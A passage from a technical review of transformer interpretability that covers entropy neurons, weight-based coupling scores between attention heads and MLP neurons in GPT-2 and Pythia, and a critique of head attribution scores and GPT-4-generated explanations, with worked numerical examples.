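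These neurons seem to work as a hedge. The strongest one in GPT-2 small slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. When a sequence of 100 tokens is repeated once, the model becomes very confident on the second copy. Capping this neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to a further 70%.

When three attention heads that detect repetition were forced to attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's activation dropped close to its level on the first pass. The heads were therefore driving a neuron that strongly affects the model's confidence, although its direct contributions to the logits are close to zero.

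A second group, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, also affects confidence, but through the logits. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies. DLA can detect them only if it is measured across the whole vocabulary, because their contribution to any single token may be unremarkable.

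### Later tests of entropy neurons

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes LayerNorm from every size of GPT-2. The neurons that had regulated confidence became inactive, as one would expect if they depended on the divisor. The largest model's loss rose by only 0.03, so GPT-2 can adapt to losing this mechanism with little harm to its average predictions.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why base models differ in confidence from versions that had received further training, such as instruction tuning. It selected ten candidate entropy neurons from the last MLP layer of each model. The two versions shared most of these neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that they cannot explain the difference in confidence. But this evidence comes from weights alone. The same neuron could fire more strongly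 after further training, which would change its effect on confidence.

Entropy neurons may also do more than regulate confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons switched the model between following the prompt and following its training more often than ablating random neurons did, based on 100 random sets. Dividing all logits by a larger number can't by itself change which token ranks first, except through constant terms such as LayerNorm's bias. So either these neurons also have some direct effect, or the ablation pushed the models into an unusual state.

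### What direct contributions still measure

DLA's arithmetic is still correct for entropy neurons. In the example, A's logit of 1.00 is the 5 that other components wrote, divided by the actual divisor of 5. None of that 5 comes from the neuron, so its contribution is correctly zero. DLA is narrower than ablation because it shows exactly how the components' outputs add up to the logit once the scale is fixed, but not what determined the scale. The neuron affects DLA's results only by changing the size of all the other contributions.

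For the same reason, a component's direct contributions are hard to compare across prompts. Suppose a head writes the same vector on two prompts, but an entropy neuron raises the divisor from 3 to 5 on the second. The head's direct contribution then falls by 40%, even though its output is the same.

Researchers can also freeze the divisor during an ablation, which removes the self-repair due to normalisation. Rushing and Nanda suggest this to keep a model closer to its normal behaviour. But freezing also hides what entropy neurons do, so it is better to run the ablation with and without freezing and report the difference. For a final-layer neuron, this difference measures the effect of normalisation. For an earlier component, the effect measured with the final divisor frozen still includes the responses of later heads and MLP layers.

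A total effect can mislead in the opposite direction. If later components fully compensate for a missing head, its total effect is zero, even though the head supplied part of the logit in the original run. So if ablating a head that feeds a next-token neuron changes the output only slightly, the neuron may still have used the head.

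## Coupling between heads and neurons measured from the weights

The model's fixed weights determine whether a head can drive a given neuron. The strength of the effect on a particular prompt also depends on where the head attends and what information is at those positions. Researchers can measure the part that depends on the weights without running the model.

### From two heads to a head and a neuron

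Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can multiply an earlier component's output weights by a later component's input weights. The product gives implicit "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, even across many layers. They used this idea to measure composition, the extent to which one head uses what another has written. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, its keys or its values, so there are three composition scores, all of the same form:

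composition score = ‖**A** **M**‖ / (‖**A**‖ ‖**M**‖)

Here **M** is the earlier head's value-output matrix. For values, **A** is the later head's value-output matrix. For keys and queries, **A** is the matrix that turns a pair of stream vectors into an attention score. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the division removes the effect of both matrices' overall size.

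Elhage and colleagues applied the scores to a two-layer model without MLP layers and subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. They found substantial composition only through the keys, between a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token and several second-layer induction heads. An induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A software bug caused an error in their original diagram of the scores, which they later corrected.

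Wang extends the score to any pair of components and calls it the coupling coefficient. For a head and a neuron, the neuron's input weights **r** take the place of **A**, as a matrix with a single row. Multiplying that row by **M** gives a vector, and the score becomes

*C* = ‖**M**ᵀ**r**‖ / (‖**M**‖ ‖**r**‖)

The vector **M**ᵀ**r** is the neuron's input weights mapped back through the head. It shows which directions in the head's input would change the neuron's pre-activation. Wang first folds LayerNorm's gain and centring into the weights that read from the residual stream. LayerNorm's remaining divisor scales every head's contribution to a neuron by the same factor at a given position, so it doesn't affect which heads couple most strongly to that neuron.

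In a stream with three entries, suppose a head turns the input (1, 0, 0) into (0, 2, 0), turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), and ignores the third entry. Then ‖**M**‖ is √5, or about 2.24, and three possible neurons would score as follows:

| Neuron's input weights | **M**ᵀ**r** | *C* | *C*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.2 |

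The head never writes to the first entry, so it can't affect the first neuron. It can affect the other two, and it writes more strongly along the direction that the second neuron reads.

The coefficient has no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the head excites the neuron or suppresses it. A neuron with input weights (0, −1, 0) would also score 0.89, although every input to the head that raises one neuron's pre-activation would lower the other's. Gated neurons would need two scores, one for each vector of input weights, but none of the models Wang studied has gated neurons.

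### The chance level

The squared scores in the table add up to 1, so their average is 1/3. The squared scores for any head add up to 1 over any complete set of perpendicular directions, because the squared lengths of **M**ᵀ**r** then add up to ‖**M**‖². A neuron with randomly oriented input weights therefore has an expected *C*² of 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream. Wang proves that this holds for every type of connection, whatever the sizes of the weights. Typical chance values of *C* are near 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, and near 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, which has a width of 4,096.

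The highest possible score can also be low. A value-output matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 perpendicular output directions, each with its own gain, which is the factor by which the head stretches its input along the way. If *q*ₖ is the share of the total squared gain that belongs to direction *k*, and θₖ is the angle between that direction and the neuron's input weights, then

*C*² = Σₖ *q*ₖ cos² θₖ

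Suppose all 64 gains are equal and the neuron's input weights lie entirely within the space the head can write to. Then the squared cosines add up to 1 and each *q*ₖ is 1/64, so *C* is 0.125. This is the highest score any neuron could have with this head, though a researcher used to judging cosines might mistake it for a weak connection.

Real heads have unequal gains, which raises the maximum possible score. If one direction had half of the total squared gain and the other 63 shared the rest equally, a neuron reading along that direction would score 0.71. A neuron reading along one of the others would score 0.09, even though both neurons' input weights lie entirely within the head's write space.

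Chance scores vary more for the second kind of head as well. Wang therefore standardises each score by subtracting the expected value of *C*² and dividing by its standard deviation under random rotations of one component relative to the other. For a head and a neuron, Wang's formula for the variance simplifies to

variance of *C*² = 2 (Σₖ *q*ₖ² − 1/*d*) / (*d*(*d* + 2))

The same raw score of 0.06 then has a different meaning for the two heads:

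| Head's gains | Highest possible *C* | Expected *C*² by chance | Standard deviation | Standardised score of *C* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in 64 directions | 0.125 | 0.0013 | 0.00022 | 10.4 |
| Half in one direction | 0.71 | 0.0013 | 0.00092 | 2.5 |

A neuron with a score of 0.06 is far outside the chance range for the first head but only moderately outside it for the second. Even a standardised score of 2.5 is weak evidence when there are many pairs. GPT-2 small has 2,875,392 head-to-neuron pairs in which the head comes first. If chance scores were roughly normal, about 65,000 of these pairs would have standardised scores above 2 with random weights.

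### A map of seven models

Wang computed these coefficients for three sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of Pythia, and GPT-Neo-125M. The "communication map" covers 18 types of connection, including head to head, head to neuron, neuron to head and neuron to neuron. For GPT-2 small, it contains about 633 million pairs, less than half a percent of which run from a head to a neuron. Pythia-160M has 2,433,024 head-to-neuron pairs, fewer than GPT-2 small, because its attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel.

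Pairs of heads are rarely oriented at random. For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% scored at least two below. Wang calls the low-scoring pairs avoidant, because the later head reads along directions that the earlier head mostly does not write to. Both patterns are products of training. With random weights, only about 2% of pairs passed each threshold. In Pythia-160M, most key-composition pairs were already above chance after 1,000 training steps, and avoidance appeared later.

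Most pairs of neurons, by contrast, have coefficients close to chance. For two neurons, the coefficient is the absolute cosine between one's output weights and the other's input weights. Random directions would give about 14 pairs above 0.2 among the 623 million in GPT-2 small, but the trained model has 140,927, and 2,066 of them exceed 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these strongly aligned pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

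Wang reports much less about heads driving neurons. In a layer-by-layer summary of GPT-2, first-layer heads were on balance avoidant towards neurons in their own layer. Wang didn't single out individual head-to-neuron connections as exceptional, although the study did so for heads.

That selection used a stricter standard than chance because nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 small score at least two standard deviations above chance. Wang compared each pair with the typical score for the same type of connection spanning the same number of layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. A researcher looking for the heads that drive a particular neuron would need a similar comparison, because a score above chance may be ordinary in a trained model.

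### What the ablations tested

To check that the map reflects how models work, Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small into communities with many strong internal connections. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which Wang had identified from their attention. Wang tested the model on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that copies from context predicts the second half much better than the first, and Wang measured how much of this advantage disappeared after replacing the outputs of selected heads with their averages.

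Each set of ablated heads had five random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads ablated | Number | Copying lost | Median control | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
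| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The figure of 94.7% is partly expected, because Wang chose this community for its induction heads, and those alone account for 60.8%. The other members provide a better test of the map. Ablating only the 24 heads outside the known mechanism had an effect within the range of their controls. But ablating them together with the previous-token head destroyed 72.9% of the copying, far more than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that some of the 24 can compensate for the loss of the previous-token head, as backup heads do in studies of self-repair, and that grouping heads by their weights put them in the right community.

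The controls were less convincing in some other models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of copying, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, so a control matched by layer had to include 222 community heads, and ablating it destroyed 90.5% of copying. Ablating a control of the same size drawn only from heads outside the community destroyed 2.9%.

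None of these experiments tested a connection from a head to a neuron. Wang's only neuron ablation concerned connections from neurons to heads. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly their output weights couple to the five induction heads, then replaced the activations of the highest-ranked ones with their averages. In GPT-2 small, the top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1% of copying and the top 1,000 for 19.5%, compared with a median of 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

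In Pythia-160M, the top 1,000 accounted for 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for the controls. But the ablation also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, a large increase that suggests broader damage. The ranking appears to identify neurons that matter for copying, at least in GPT-2 small. However, replacing a neuron's activation removes its effect on every later component, so the result doesn't show that the neurons acted through their coupling to the induction heads.

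### Measuring overlap without the gains

Wang's coefficient gives more weight to directions with large gains. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, consider this a flaw in the original composition score, because a few dominant directions can hide how much two heads overlap overall. Their Projection Kernel compares only the spaces that the heads' weights span. It finds the closest pair of directions in the two spaces, then the next closest pair at right angles to the earlier ones, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles within each pair. For heads in GPT-2 small, the sum ranges from 0, when the spaces are at right angles, to 64, when they are identical.

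The two scores rank most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself, but the two scores still give quite different lists of the strongest connections. The Projection Kernel's list has more connections between heads with known roles in identifying the indirect object of a sentence, as in the earlier prompt about Alice and Bob.

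Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that the composition score changes if one stretches the residual stream along some direction and adjusts the weights on both sides to compensate. The Projection Kernel has the same weakness, since stretching changes the angles between subspaces.

They studied only attention heads. The natural equivalent for a head and a neuron would be the share of the neuron's squared input weights that lies within the head's write space. This share is 1 when the input weights lie entirely within that space, and it averages 64/768, or about 8%, by chance in GPT-2 small. In the three-entry example, the share would be 1 for both the neuron with a coupling coefficient of 0.89 and the one with 0.45.

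Ignoring the gains loses useful information about what drives a neuron, because the head in the example writes twice as strongly along one direction as along the other. But a large gain only matters if the head receives inputs that use it, and neither score accounts for those inputs.

### Context-sensitive neurons in the first layer

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, each head attends to vectors that combine only a token embedding and a position embedding, so one can compute in advance what it would write for every token in the vocabulary. Alex Gibson uses this in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* to find neurons such as the one mentioned earlier that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

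The main obstacle is the softmax in the attention weights, which makes the weight on each token depend on all the others. Gibson approximates the weight on an earlier token *i* as

attention weight = (*p*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ) / *D*

where *p*ᵢ depends on the token's position, *k*ᵢ depends on which token it is, and the denominator *D* is the sum of *p* × *k* over all positions. Both factors also depend on the current token, which Gibson holds fixed as " the", halfway through the model's maximum text length. Separating position from content requires an approximation to LayerNorm, which typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

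The method uses six of the layer's twelve heads (numbers 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), whose attention is broad and depends little on content. For these heads, *D* is a weighted average over many tokens, so it changes little from one text to another. If tokens were independent, averaging over 500 equally weighted tokens instead of five would reduce the random variation to a tenth. Gibson therefore measures *D* for each of the six heads on a single "calibration text" and reuses the values for every other text.

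With *D* fixed, each earlier token makes its own contribution to the neuron's input. The six heads also have similar position weightings, which Gibson replaces with their median. Their combined contribution to a neuron's pre-activation then becomes approximately

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *c*(token *i*)

The number *c* is a token's contribution to this neuron's input through all six heads. It includes the heads' value-output matrices, the neuron's input weights and the fixed denominators, so each neuron has a table with one entry per vocabulary token. In this linear summary of the surrounding text, a token's effect depends only on its position and its table entry.

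Gibson then selected neurons with at least 20 large entries in their tables. For the Commonwealth English neuron, number 704, the most positive tokens include "favour", "colour", "programme", "London" and "BBC", and the most negative include "favor", "color", "program", "Texas" and "baseball". Because the list includes places and institutions, the neuron appears to respond to the variety of English or the country a text is about, not just spelling. It wasn't active on the calibration text, so Gibson didn't need an example of Commonwealth English to find it. Other neurons' tables featured astronomy, religion, medical research and programming.

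To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and measured what the six heads contributed to each selected neuron. The median correlation with the predicted contribution was 0.95, and the approximation typically left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", because these change the denominators. For example, for a neuron that responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on passages from the Bible.

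These results give the most direct evidence that the weights can show which text will drive a neuron through particular heads. They cover only the six heads' contribution to the neuron's pre-activation, which also depends on the current token, the other heads and the bias. Gibson didn't test how the neurons affect the model's predictions. The method depends on GPT-2's position embeddings and would be much harder to apply to Pythia, where a head's preference for one token over another can change with position.

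Gibson's findings can be reconciled with Wang's observation that first-layer heads in GPT-2 tend to avoid neurons in their own layer, because Wang's summary covers all 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in the layer, while Gibson looked for a minority of neurons with unusually strong responses to six heads. The two methods also treat a head's input differently, since Gibson uses the embeddings of real tokens and the coupling coefficient weights every possible input direction equally.

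### When a strong coupling carries nothing

The coefficient's main limitation is that it weights all input directions equally. If a head's input were equally likely to point in any direction, *C*² would be the average squared contribution to the neuron's pre-activation, divided by the product of the head's average squared output length and the squared length of the neuron's input weights. Real inputs are far from evenly spread across directions. In the three-entry example, if the head only receives inputs along (0, 1, 0), it always writes along the third entry. It then never affects the neuron with a coefficient of 0.89, while the neuron with a coefficient of 0.45 receives everything it writes.

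Wang accepts this objection and says the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". The correlation between strongly aligned neurons is some evidence that such channels carry information, but this evidence doesn't transfer easily to heads. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so a later neuron that reads along that direction receives input whenever the earlier one fires. A head's output can point anywhere in a 64-dimensional space, and the weights don't determine which part of that space it uses on ordinary text.

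The neuron may not respond even when the head writes along the neuron's input direction. The neuron's bias or the outputs of other heads may keep its pre-activation so low that its activation stays near zero. The head may also write very little because it attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token. These conditions vary with the prompt.

A head with a weak coupling can also add a lot to a neuron's pre-activation, because the coefficient ignores the size of the head's output. Suppose a neuron's input weights have length 1. A head output of length 50 with a cosine of 0.036 to those weights adds 1.8 to the pre-activation, while an output of length 5 with a cosine of 0.2 adds 1.0. A researcher who kept only the head with the stronger alignment would miss the larger contribution.

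The coupling coefficient is better for choosing candidate heads than for ruling heads out. A coefficient of exactly zero does rule out a direct connection, but trained heads and neurons will almost never be exactly orthogonal. Finding which candidates contribute on a given prompt requires using each head's actual output, and testing whether the neuron's response depends on that contribution requires intervening on the path between them.

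## How much a head adds to a neuron's input on a given prompt

Researchers use "interaction" between a head and a neuron to mean two different things. One is the coupling coefficient, which measures how well the weights would let the head influence the neuron. The other is the part of the neuron's pre-activation that the head actually supplies on a given prompt.

### Deriving the head attribution score

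Let **s** be the stream just before an MLP layer at some position, σ its standard deviation, and **γ** and **β** the gain and bias of the LayerNorm there. With σ frozen, a neuron with input weights **r** and bias *b* has the pre-activation

*z* = (**r′** · **s**) / σ + **r** · **β** + *b*

where **r′** is **r** multiplied entry by entry by **γ** and then centred. Since **s** is a sum of outputs, a head that wrote **h** at this position supplied (**r′** · **h**) / σ. Neo and colleagues use a simpler quantity, which they call the head attribution score:

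score = **r** · **h**

The score is the head's unnormalised contribution to the neuron's input, and it omits the neuron's bias. It is zero for heads in later layers than the neuron.

In the toy model used earlier for direct logit contributions, the divisor before the MLP layer is 1, so the terms add up without further adjustment:

| Term | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | 1 | 0 |
| **h1** | 2 | 1 |
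| **h2** | −1 | 0 |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Pre-activation | 1 | 1 |

The first head adds 2 to neuron 1's pre-activation, but the other three terms add up to −1, so the total is only 1. Because a head's share can exceed 100% in this way, a percentage of the pre-activation is hard to interpret.

As with the coupling coefficient, leaving out the divisor doesn't change how the heads rank for a neuron on one prompt, but it matters when comparing prompts. With a divisor of 2, the three outputs would add only 1 to neuron 1's input, the bias would cancel this, and the neuron would not activate, though both heads' scores would be the same as before. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* includes the divisor in its formula, and Gibson relies on the divisor varying little in the first layer of GPT-2 small once the position and the current token are fixed.

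Omitting the gain can change the ranking of the heads. Suppose a neuron's input weights are (1, 1) and the gain is 2 for the first entry and 0.1 for the second. Ignoring centring, a head that writes (1, 0) supplies 2 before division, and a head that writes (0, 3) supplies 0.3. Their raw dot products, 1 and 3, rank them in the opposite order. The printed formula is therefore reliable only if the input weights already include the gain. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, merges the gain and bias into the next layer's weights in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module.

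Computing the score also requires the head's output as it is added to the residual stream, after multiplication by the output matrix. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines a head's output as its weighted average of values before that multiplication. In GPT-2 that vector has 64 entries, fewer than a neuron has input weights, so one can't take the dot product of the two.

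### Constant outputs

A head can have a high score on every prompt simply because it always writes roughly the same vector. To see this, split its output into its average **μ** over varied text and the rest:

score = **r** · **μ** + **r** · (**h** − **μ**)

Only the second term depends on the prompt. Suppose head A scores 5 on each of four prompts, while head B scores 0, 4, 0 and 4. Head A has the higher average, but only head B contributes to the differences in the neuron's input between these prompts. Subtracting each head's average leaves 0 for A on every prompt, and −2, 2, −2 and 2 for B.

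Part of the constant comes from the head's value bias, a fixed vector that the model adds to the value at every position. Attention weights sum to 1, so this vector passes through in full whichever positions the head attends to. TransformerLens can move it into the attention layer's output bias, where it no longer counts as part of any head's contribution.

Attention to the beginning of the text can have a similar effect. The first position can't receive information from later ones, so a fixed opening marker produces the same vector on every prompt, and a head that attends mostly to the marker writes nearly the same output each time. Splitting the score by source position shows whether this has happened. In the notation used earlier for attention heads,

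score at position *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (**r** · **M** **x**ⱼ)

Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker and 10% to the word "early". If their terms in brackets are 4 and 8, the marker supplies 2.8 and "early" supplies 0.8, although only "early" has anything to do with this prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace neurons' activations back to input tokens and leave out the marker in all their experiments.

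A constant contribution can still be necessary, because it acts like an addition to the neuron's bias and the neuron might never fire without it. So the full score is appropriate for asking what raised the neuron's input, and the score with the average subtracted is better for asking why the neuron fired on this prompt. The subtracted score depends on which texts are used to compute the average.

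### From neurons to heads in GPT-2 Large

The main study of the score on real prompts is by Neo and colleagues. They adapted a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which had GPT-4 write short descriptions of when neurons fire. OpenAI acknowledged that these descriptions did not cover the mechanisms that make a neuron fire or its effects on later components. For next-token neurons, the output weights give some information about these effects because they indicate which token the neuron promotes. Neo and colleagues used attention heads to investigate what makes the neurons fire.

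They started with the 200 next-token neurons they had picked, 40 from each of GPT-2 Large's last five layers, and ran the model on 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a public collection that includes books, code and academic writing. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts that activated it most. They then cut text from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation, and discarded any prompt still longer than 100 tokens. This reduced a full news article about a baseball stadium in Oakland to a few words ending in "baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word was "go".

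A head counted as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean head score. Because this threshold is relative, heads can pass it even if none of them matters much. A neuron in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large has between 640 and 720 heads in its own or earlier layers, and if their scores were normally distributed, about 15 would count as active on every prompt. The rule also leaves out heads with strongly negative scores, which lower the neuron's input, and it doesn't compare heads with the MLP layers that also contribute to that input.

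Next, Neo and colleagues selected heads that were active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts. They gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts, along with the token the head supposedly helped to predict, and asked it to explain the difference. To test each explanation, they took 10 new high-activation prompts from a separate part of The Pile and had GPT-4 classify them as active or inactive using only the explanation.

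The 25% to 75% rule removes heads that are active on every prompt, which excludes the most obvious cases of constant output. But a head with constant output can still pass, because the threshold depends on the other heads' scores. Suppose one head always scores 3 and the 99 others score 0. The threshold is then about 0.6, and the head counts as active. If another head scores 20 on the next prompt, the threshold rises to about 4.2 and the first head counts as inactive, although its output hasn't changed. GPT-4 would then be looking for a property of the prompts that activates the first head, when only the other head's score had changed.

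### Different heads for different contexts

In the clearest examples, a head activates a next-token neuron in only one kind of context. One head was active for the "as" neuron on prompts like "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not on "other kinds of work, such as" or "whatever he wants so long as". GPT-4 described the active prompts as indicating an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with a speed or level.

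Two heads can also drive the same neuron in different contexts. For the "number" neuron, one head is active in phrases about ranking, such as "number one", and another in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". For the "day" neuron in GPT-2 Medium, one head is active when the text is about what may "one day" happen, and another for "present-day" and "modern-day".

The neuron's output weights show only that it promotes "number". The scores suggest that the model reaches that prediction by more than one route, and that the routes correspond to different uses of the word. They also reveal more than heads copying a word from earlier in the prompt, since "passport" can lead to "number" even when "number" hasn't appeared before.

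Some explanations worked well on new text. For a head associated with the "way" neuron, GPT-4 proposed that the head responds to "all the way" in the sense of a complete path or extent. Using this explanation, GPT-4 correctly classified all eight test examples that Neo and colleagues list. Three were active and five were inactive, including "give way" and "it does not work that way". This strongly supports the explanation, though they chose this example to illustrate success.

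### How good were the explanations?

The average result was much weaker. Neo and colleagues rated each explanation with a head explanation score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is meant to represent guessing. The mean was 0.575 with 20 prompts per neuron, and almost the same with 10 (0.571) or 30 (0.565). So a typical explanation hardly helped GPT-4 predict the head's activity.

The formula makes even this modest result hard to interpret. The text describes the score as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but the printed formula is

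½ [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN count the prompts that GPT-4 correctly labelled active and inactive, and FP and FN count those it wrongly labelled active and inactive. The first ratio is the share of GPT-4's "active" labels that were correct, usually called precision. The true positive rate is the share of truly active prompts that GPT-4 labelled active, TP / (TP + FN). Similarly, the second ratio is the share of "inactive" labels that were correct, rather than the true negative rate.

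The two versions can differ a lot. If a head is active on three of ten test prompts, two possible sets of answers would score as follows:

| GPT-4's answers | Printed formula | Average of true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Labels one of the three active, and the rest inactive | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Labels all ten inactive | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The 0.70 comes from another rule in the study, which says that if one of the two ratios is undefined, the score is the other one. This rule suggests that Neo and colleagues used the formula as printed. They excluded heads whose test prompts were all active or all inactive, so the true rates would always have been defined and the rule would have been unnecessary.

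Under the printed formula, GPT-4 can score above 0.5 by giving the same answer every time. If it always answered "inactive" and heads were active on 40% of the test prompts on average, the mean score would be 0.6, higher than the reported 0.575. So the mean alone doesn't show that the explanations were informative. Giving GPT-4 explanations written for other heads would have been a useful control, because any tendency to favour one answer would affect both conditions.

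Neo and colleagues compared next-token neurons with 20 random neurons from each of the last five layers. They measured the skew of each group's scores, which is negative when most scores are high with a tail of low ones. The skew was −0.13 for next-token neurons and +0.23 for random neurons, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations were less useful for the random ones. But skew measures the shape of a distribution, not how high the scores are, and for next-token neurons it also varied with the number of prompts, from +0.02 with 10 to −0.05 with 30. A difference of this size between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that next-token neurons are special.

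With ten test prompts per head, some high scores will also be due to luck. If a head is active on five of the ten and GPT-4 guesses at random, GPT-4 will classify at least eight correctly about 5% of the time. Among 200 pairs of heads and neurons, about 11 explanations would appear good by chance. The best examples are more convincing because their explanations pick out recognisable phrases, but the study doesn't reliably estimate how many such heads there are.

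### Other models and Pythia's parallel layers

Neo and colleagues repeated the procedure on four other models, using 20 next-token neurons and only the last three layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and the last four of GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-1.4B. The scores again leaned towards the high end, and the examples closely resemble those from GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 small, a head drives a "then" neuron after "if" conditions in shell scripts, and in Pythia-160M, another drives an "about" neuron in phrases such as "very little is known about".

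The scoring rule includes heads in the same layer as the neuron, which is correct for GPT-2 but not for Pythia, whose attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel. Neo and colleagues mention no adjustment for this. For each neuron in the last three layers of Pythia-160M, 12 of the 120 to 144 heads scored have no connection to it.

Such a head could still get a good explanation. Both the head and the neuron read from the same stream, so both might respond to "known about", and the head might write along the direction that the neuron reads. GPT-4 could then predict the head's activity perfectly, even though the neuron never receives its output. The explanation score measures whether a description predicts a dot product, which can be computed whether or not the two components are connected.

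The published examples seem unaffected by this problem. Neo and colleagues list four head-neuron pairs for Pythia-160M, with neurons in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) and heads numbered 0, 71, 80 and 10. If heads are numbered consecutively through the layers, with 12 in each, these are in layers 0, 5, 6 and 0, all upstream of their neurons. The flaw may still have affected the overall distribution for Pythia by including unconnected heads and shifting the threshold for the others.

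### Removing the heads

Neo and colleagues also tested whether the heads matter for the prediction. They measured how much the probability of the neuron's token changed when they replaced one head's output with zero, both on prompts where the head was active and on prompts where it was inactive. If a head helps to predict "as" only in phrases like "as early as", removing it should lower the probability of "as" more in those phrases than elsewhere.

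It did, in all three sizes of GPT-2. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, gave *p*-values from about 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 small to 10⁻²³ in GPT-2 Large. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but *p*-values don't measure the size of an effect, and these may be lower for the larger models partly because there were more neurons and prompts. The drops in probability were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest this was because similar heads were active in the same contexts or because backup heads filled in, a form of self-repair.

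Zeroing a head removes its entire output, including any constant part, on both active and inactive prompts, so a head that always wrote the same vector should produce roughly similar drops on both. The difference between the drops is therefore evidence that the score reflects something specific to the prompt.

Removing a head takes its output away from every later component and from the unembedding, so the fall in the token's probability isn't evidence that the effect passes through the neuron. If the head that responds to "as early as" also raises the logit of "as" directly, the probability would fall on the same prompts even if the neuron played no part. Neo and colleagues interpret the result as support for the idea that heads help to predict a token "by firing its next-token neuron", but to support that idea they would have needed to change only what the neuron received from the head.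 They didn't run this ablation on the Pythia models.

### Repeated phrases

GPT-4 consistently failed to explain one group of heads. These were active only when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase and the neuron's token was about to follow, as in "How many minutes are there between 4:18 PM ... How many minutes are there". This is how induction heads behave. GPT-4 instead wrote that the active prompts had "a more complex context or multiple ideas", or attributed the difference to their length.

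The prompts differed in length only because of how Neo and colleagues shortened them. Removing the first occurrence of a repeated phrase would have reduced the neuron's activation too much, so prompts that repeated a phrase stayed long. GPT-4 may also have struggled because each active prompt repeated a different phrase, which left them with no words in common. Some low explanation scores therefore reflect GPT-4's limits rather than irregular behaviour by the head.

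Attention patterns would have made the answer much easier to find. HeadVis, a viewer that Anthropic researchers presented in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, shows which earlier tokens a head attends to. In one example, "I'm" attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". The researchers also used the viewer to find "fuzzy" induction heads, which match words across languages or words with their opposites. An explainer that sees only the prompt's text would find these heads even harder to identify.

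### The effect of choosing the strongest prompts

Neo and colleagues studied only the top 0.2% of prompts for each neuron, and they acknowledge that this may miss subtler behaviour. This selection can also make heads look specialised when they aren't. Suppose two heads each add 3 to a neuron's input on a random half of all prompts, independently of each other, and a prompt makes the neuron's top list if the heads add at least 3 in total. Each head is then active on two-thirds of the listed prompts, which is within the 25% to 75% range. On the listed prompts, whenever one head is inactive the other is active, even though their activity is unrelated across all prompts.

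This weakens any inference that two heads take turns by design. Testing that inference would require prompts on which the neuron is moderately active or silent. It doesn't undermine the finding that one head responds to "passport number", since that concerns what the head responds to.

Earlier research found that a neuron can appear to respond to one concept in one dataset and to a different concept in another. Neo and colleagues used varied text, which offers some protection against this problem. Their table of 50 head-neuron pairs shows that, for 46 of them, the prompts came from at least three of The Pile's component datasets. But they considered only neurons whose token is a whole word, so the results may not extend to neurons that promote fragments of words.

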